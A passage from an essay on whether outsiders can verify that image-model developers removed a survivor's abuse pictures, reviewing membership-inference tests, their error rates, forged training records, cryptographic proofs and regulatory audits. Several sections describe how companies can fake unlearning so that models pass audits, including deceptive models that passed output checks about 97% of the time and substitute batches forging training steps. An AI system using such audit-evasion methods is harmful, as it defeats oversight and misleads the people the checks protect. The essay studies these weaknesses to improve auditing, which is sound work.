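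The survivor with the letter already knows her picture was in the data and wants to know whether the company really removed it. Suppose there is an even chance that it did, so that 100 of every 200 people with such letters had their pictures removed. The same test gives a clean result for 99 of those 100. It also gives a clean result for 50 of the other 100, because it misses half of the pictures that are still there. So 50 of the 149 clean results, or 34%, are for pictures that were never removed.

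A positive result would be much more informative, since 50 of the 51 positive results would come from companies that had removed nothing. The test is therefore far better at showing that a company's letter is false than at showing that it is true.

Real tests of image models are mostly worse than the one in the example. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's noise estimate under a picture's own caption with its estimates under other captions. If moving towards another caption's estimate would reduce the error, the model probably never trained on that picture and caption together. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned on sets of 416 to 10,000 pictures, the test caught 27% to 48% of those pictures, with 1% false alarms. On the released version 1.5, it caught only about 10% of the training pictures,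 with 5% false alarms. At the rates for version 1.5, 49% of the clean results in the example would come from companies that had removed nothing, so the survivor would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's outputs. The test rewords a picture's caption in various ways, generates pictures from each version, and measures how closely they resemble the original. If the model was trained on the original, the generated pictures tend to stay closer to it as the wording changes. On four versions of Stable Diffusion, the test identified 14% to 18% of individual training pictures, with a 5% false alarm rate. It did far better with groups of 30. Given one group from the training data and one from outside it, the test would score the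 training group higher more than 95% of the time.

Pooling might help a survivor if the developer used dozens of her pictures. But running Qi and colleagues' test on abuse images would mean trying to generate new ones, which hardly anyone may lawfully do. Cha and colleagues' test generates no images, but it still needs the photograph, so a hotline would probably have to run it. A company with private weights would have to give the hotline access to the model's noise estimates.

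### The unknown rate of false alarms

All these calculations assume that the checker knows how often the test gives a false alarm. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can know this for a large commercial model. To measure the rate for one photograph, a checker would have to train the same model many times without that photograph and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the training data nor the money.

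Trying the test on pictures too new to have been in the training set can give misleading results, because newer pictures show different events, clothes and phones, and the test may be picking up these differences. Qi and colleagues describe a similar fault in an earlier study, which took its training pictures from LAION and its outside pictures from another collection. The subjects and captions in the two collections were noticeably different, so the two groups were too easy to tell apart.

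Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found another weakness that a company's lawyers could use. Tests often flag a picture that was never in the training set because it resembles one that was. If an abuser took many similar photographs on one day, a flag might mean that the developer trained on a different photograph from that day. That would be little comfort to the survivor, but it could defeat a claim about a particular file.

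A checker who has both the old and new weights can learn a little more by comparing them. If the test flagged the person's photograph in the old model but doesn't flag it in the new one, something has changed. If the test didn't flag it in the old model either, the new result is no evidence that the model has forgotten it. Anyone who can lawfully hold the photograph can make this comparison for a model whose old weights are public.

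Zhang and colleagues do accept some evidence. If a model reproduces a long or detailed piece of someone's data, coincidence is a very poor explanation. Owners can also mark their data before publishing it. For example, a photographer might add one of 1,000 faint patterns, chosen at random, to a picture. If the developer never used the picture, the chance that the model handles the chosen pattern better than all 999 others is at most one in 1,000. Calculating this doesn't require knowing what else was in the training set.

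Survivors can't use this method for abuse images that are already circulating, and nobody should circulate marked ones. A regulator could, however, publish marked pictures of furniture, wait for a company to collect them, ask for their removal, and check whether the company complied. This would test whether the company generally honours removal requests, but it wouldn't show what the company had done with any one survivor's pictures.

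### When the answers look right

Tests of a model's outputs work best when the company isn't trying to pass them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) examines how these tests perform when a company is trying to pass them.

The researchers trained image classifiers on three collections, two of everyday things and one of faces. They trained ten models on each collection and made ten removal requests per model. Some requests covered a whole category, such as every picture of one person, and others covered a scattered 10% of the pictures. They carried out the requests with six methods, including full retraining. They also submitted for audit models that had forgotten nothing but gave answers resembling those of a model that had. They repeated each audit ten times, which made 1,000 audits for each setting.

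The deceptive models passed three output-based checks, including Carlini and colleagues' membership test, about 97% of the time. Faking the result was also much faster than full retraining, taking less than ten seconds instead of about 20 minutes in one setting.

The researchers then looked inside the models, running the same pictures through the old and the new one and comparing the numbers in the intermediate layers. Since any update changes a model somewhat, they also compared the removed pictures with similar ones that the company was entitled to keep. The check uses four measures, such as whether a picture still has the same nearest neighbours inside the model. The company's claim passes only if at least two measures show a bigger change for the removed pictures than chance would explain.

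The check was 98.9% accurate for whole categories and 94.9% for scattered pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. It can also reject an honest company's claim, as it did 4% of the time when the researchers had fully retrained a model without the scattered pictures.

The check needs both models, the removed pictures, a sample of the remaining data, and a trusted system that reports the internal numbers faithfully. It doesn't need the weights or the training records. But Zhou and colleagues leave aside whether the model a company submits is the one its customers use, and a company willing to lie about removal might well submit a different one.

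The scale is also very different from that of an image generator. For the smallest scattered request, which covered 1% of the training pictures (about 500), accuracy fell to 80.6%. The 788 matches in the English part of LAION-5B make up less than one picture in 2.5 million. Nobody knows whether the check could detect the removal of so few, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

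The check also accepted the claim about 65% of the time when the researchers removed only three quarters of the scattered pictures in a request. A survivor whose picture was in the remaining quarter would then be wrongly told that the model had forgotten it.

### The same weights from different pictures

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining the weights can't settle whether a model has forgotten, because the same weights can come from different training data.

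At each training step, the program averages the changes that the pictures in a batch would make to the weights, and different batches can have the same average. If three pictures would move one weight by 2, 4 and 6 units, the average is 4, the same as for three pictures that would move it by 3, 4 and 5. Real batches have to match on every weight at once, which is much harder, but larger batches make a close match easier to find. Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used.

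Approximate unlearning counts as successful if the new model is close enough to one that the developer could have trained without the picture. If the old model already meets that standard, the company can do nothing and still satisfy the definition. Training records don't solve this problem. An auditor can take the weights recorded before a training step, apply the listed batch, and check whether the result matches the weights recorded after it. But the company holds the real records and could replace the batches that included the picture with others that give nearly the same result.

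Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They found substitute batches of 1,000 images that reproduced a training step with an error of about 0.000001. They conclude that unlearning has to be defined by what the company did, and that someone outside the company has to audit the process.

Their general proof assumes that the company can choose its batch size freely and has an unlimited supply of fresh pictures, and their experiment falls far short of forging a training history for an image generator. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, are more hopeful about records. Repeating a training step on another machine gives slightly different weights, because computers round their sums and may add the numbers in a different order. An auditor has to tolerate differences of that size, but in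 their experiments the errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who allowed only for ordinary rounding would catch them. Forgeries may improve, although Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact substitute is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

Records are therefore worth keeping, but spot checks are unlikely to catch a false claim about one person's picture. A single pass through two billion pictures in batches of 2,048 takes about a million steps, and a picture that appears once is used in only one of them. An auditor who recomputed 10,000 steps chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including that step. If the company had falsified the steps for all 788 of LAION's English matches, the same audit would almost certainly include at least one of them. Audits therefore protect a survivor much better when an authority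 checks the removal of everyone's pictures together.

The records would also be enormous. Saving four gigabytes of weights after each of a million steps would take about four million gigabytes, so a developer would save them only occasionally, and the auditor would have to recompute the steps in between. Auditors cannot use this method on models that companies trained without such records.

Auditors can use cryptography to check the process without opening the company's files. A company can publish a short code that commits it to a particular training set, and later produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a calculation followed the stated rules without revealing the data in it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning and includes defences against two published ways of forging training records. This would appeal to survivors because an auditor could check the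 removal of an abuse image without handling it.

Such a proof covers only the calculation it describes, so it can't show that the company found every cropped copy of a photograph or has no second model trained on the original data. Producing the proof also generally takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which matters a great deal for a model with a billion weights.

### Making inspection pay

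A company that expects nobody to check has a reason to do as little unlearning as possible. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat this as a problem for regulators, and cite Everalbum and Clearview as companies that kept people's data after requests to delete it. In their model of auditing, a company decides how thoroughly to unlearn and an auditor decides how many tests to run. If any test fails, the auditor fines the company and orders it to unlearn the data properly.

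The company's loss in performance is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the data it removes and ε is the number from the definition of approximate unlearning, which gets smaller as unlearning gets more thorough. Removing twice as much data at the same ε therefore loses four times as much performance. When many people ask for deletion, the company is tempted to unlearn less thoroughly, which makes it easier to catch. Lin and colleagues conclude that the auditor may do best by inspecting less as requests increase. They also find that regulators do better by announcing how intensively they will inspect, because the company then adjusts its behaviour in advance.

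One survivor's request is at the other extreme. By this formula, removing her pictures would barely reduce the model's performance because they are such a small share of the data, so a company can hardly cite lost performance as a reason to refuse. Ignoring her would still save the company the cost of the work, which the formula leaves out. Faking the removal of so little data would also be very hard to detect, so her request needs closer inspection than a large number of ordinary ones together.

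Fining a company after a single failed test would be unfair if the tests are unreliable. If an honest company takes 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least one. Regulators should respond to a failed test by examining the company's records, and fine the company only if the records confirm the failure.

Lin and colleagues also assume that complete retraining is infeasible for large models, which is too generous to some developers. Stability AI, for example, could have afforded to retrain the first Stable Diffusion, and an authority could have watched.

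### What the company's word is worth

If the company did retrain the model, the survivor got what she asked for, whether or not she can confirm it. But she may still spend years wondering, as a woman might after a former partner tells her, perhaps truthfully, that he has deleted his intimate pictures of her. How much his word reassures her depends on how he has behaved, and a company that trained on a photograph of the survivor's abuse because it didn't check its data against a hash list has behaved badly.

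Someone whose images were misused can benefit even from an assurance she can't check, because the company can be held to it. "We have removed your images" commits the company to very little. A named manager could instead swear that the company trained a new version from random weights between March and June, used a list of pictures that a hotline had checked, and withdrew the old version on 1 July. If any of this were false, a former employee, a leaked document or a court order could reveal it, so lying would be dangerous for the manager as well as the company.

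A company that sends the letter without checking that it is true wrongs her again, even if it turns out to be right, because she may stop asking once she reads it. If the company has inherited a model and can't tell what is in it, it should say so. That is less comforting, but it at least lets her decide what to do next.

If a developer can't show that it removed a survivor's pictures, it is fair to ask it to repeat the removal with an observer present. The developer could have kept a list of its training pictures and chose not to, while the survivor never had a say. An honest company may object that nobody can prove a picture is absent, and that it shouldn't lose a model over missing records. That objection has merit when it comes from a small business using someone else's weights, but less when it comes from the developer.

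### Who should inspect

The survivor shouldn't have to check the company's claim herself. She would need access to a training set that may contain other children's abuse images, and she would probably have to hand over her own. A private auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to favor the company, since it may want another contract. Independent researchers can examine public datasets and weights, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, but they can't make a company open its records.

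A public authority can check the company's claim. Lin and colleagues note that European data protection authorities already have powers to inspect AI systems and penalise companies that don't comply. The authority needn't hold any abuse images, because it could require the developer to provide hashes of every picture it used, and a hotline could compare them with the hash lists it already has. Engineers working for the authority could recompute training steps and test the old and new models. The hotline could then tell the survivor the result, if she wanted to know, without giving her name to the developer.

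This would give the authority and the hotline considerable power, including access to trade secrets and information about very vulnerable people. They should publish their methods and error rates, and tell survivors plainly when a result is uncertain. A separate body should handle complaints about them, since a survivor who receives a mistaken all-clear may have no other way to discover the error.

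Authorities would find these claims easier to check if they acted before training. A standard exact fingerprint is 32 bytes, so fingerprints for two billion pictures would fit in 64 gigabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary memory stick. Perceptual fingerprints, which can also catch altered copies, would need several times as much space. A developer could deposit a list of its training pictures' fingerprints with the authority before releasing a model, and a hotline could check the list again whenever police identified new images. A dishonest developer could leave pictures off the list, but it would have to do so before it knew which ones anyone would ask about.
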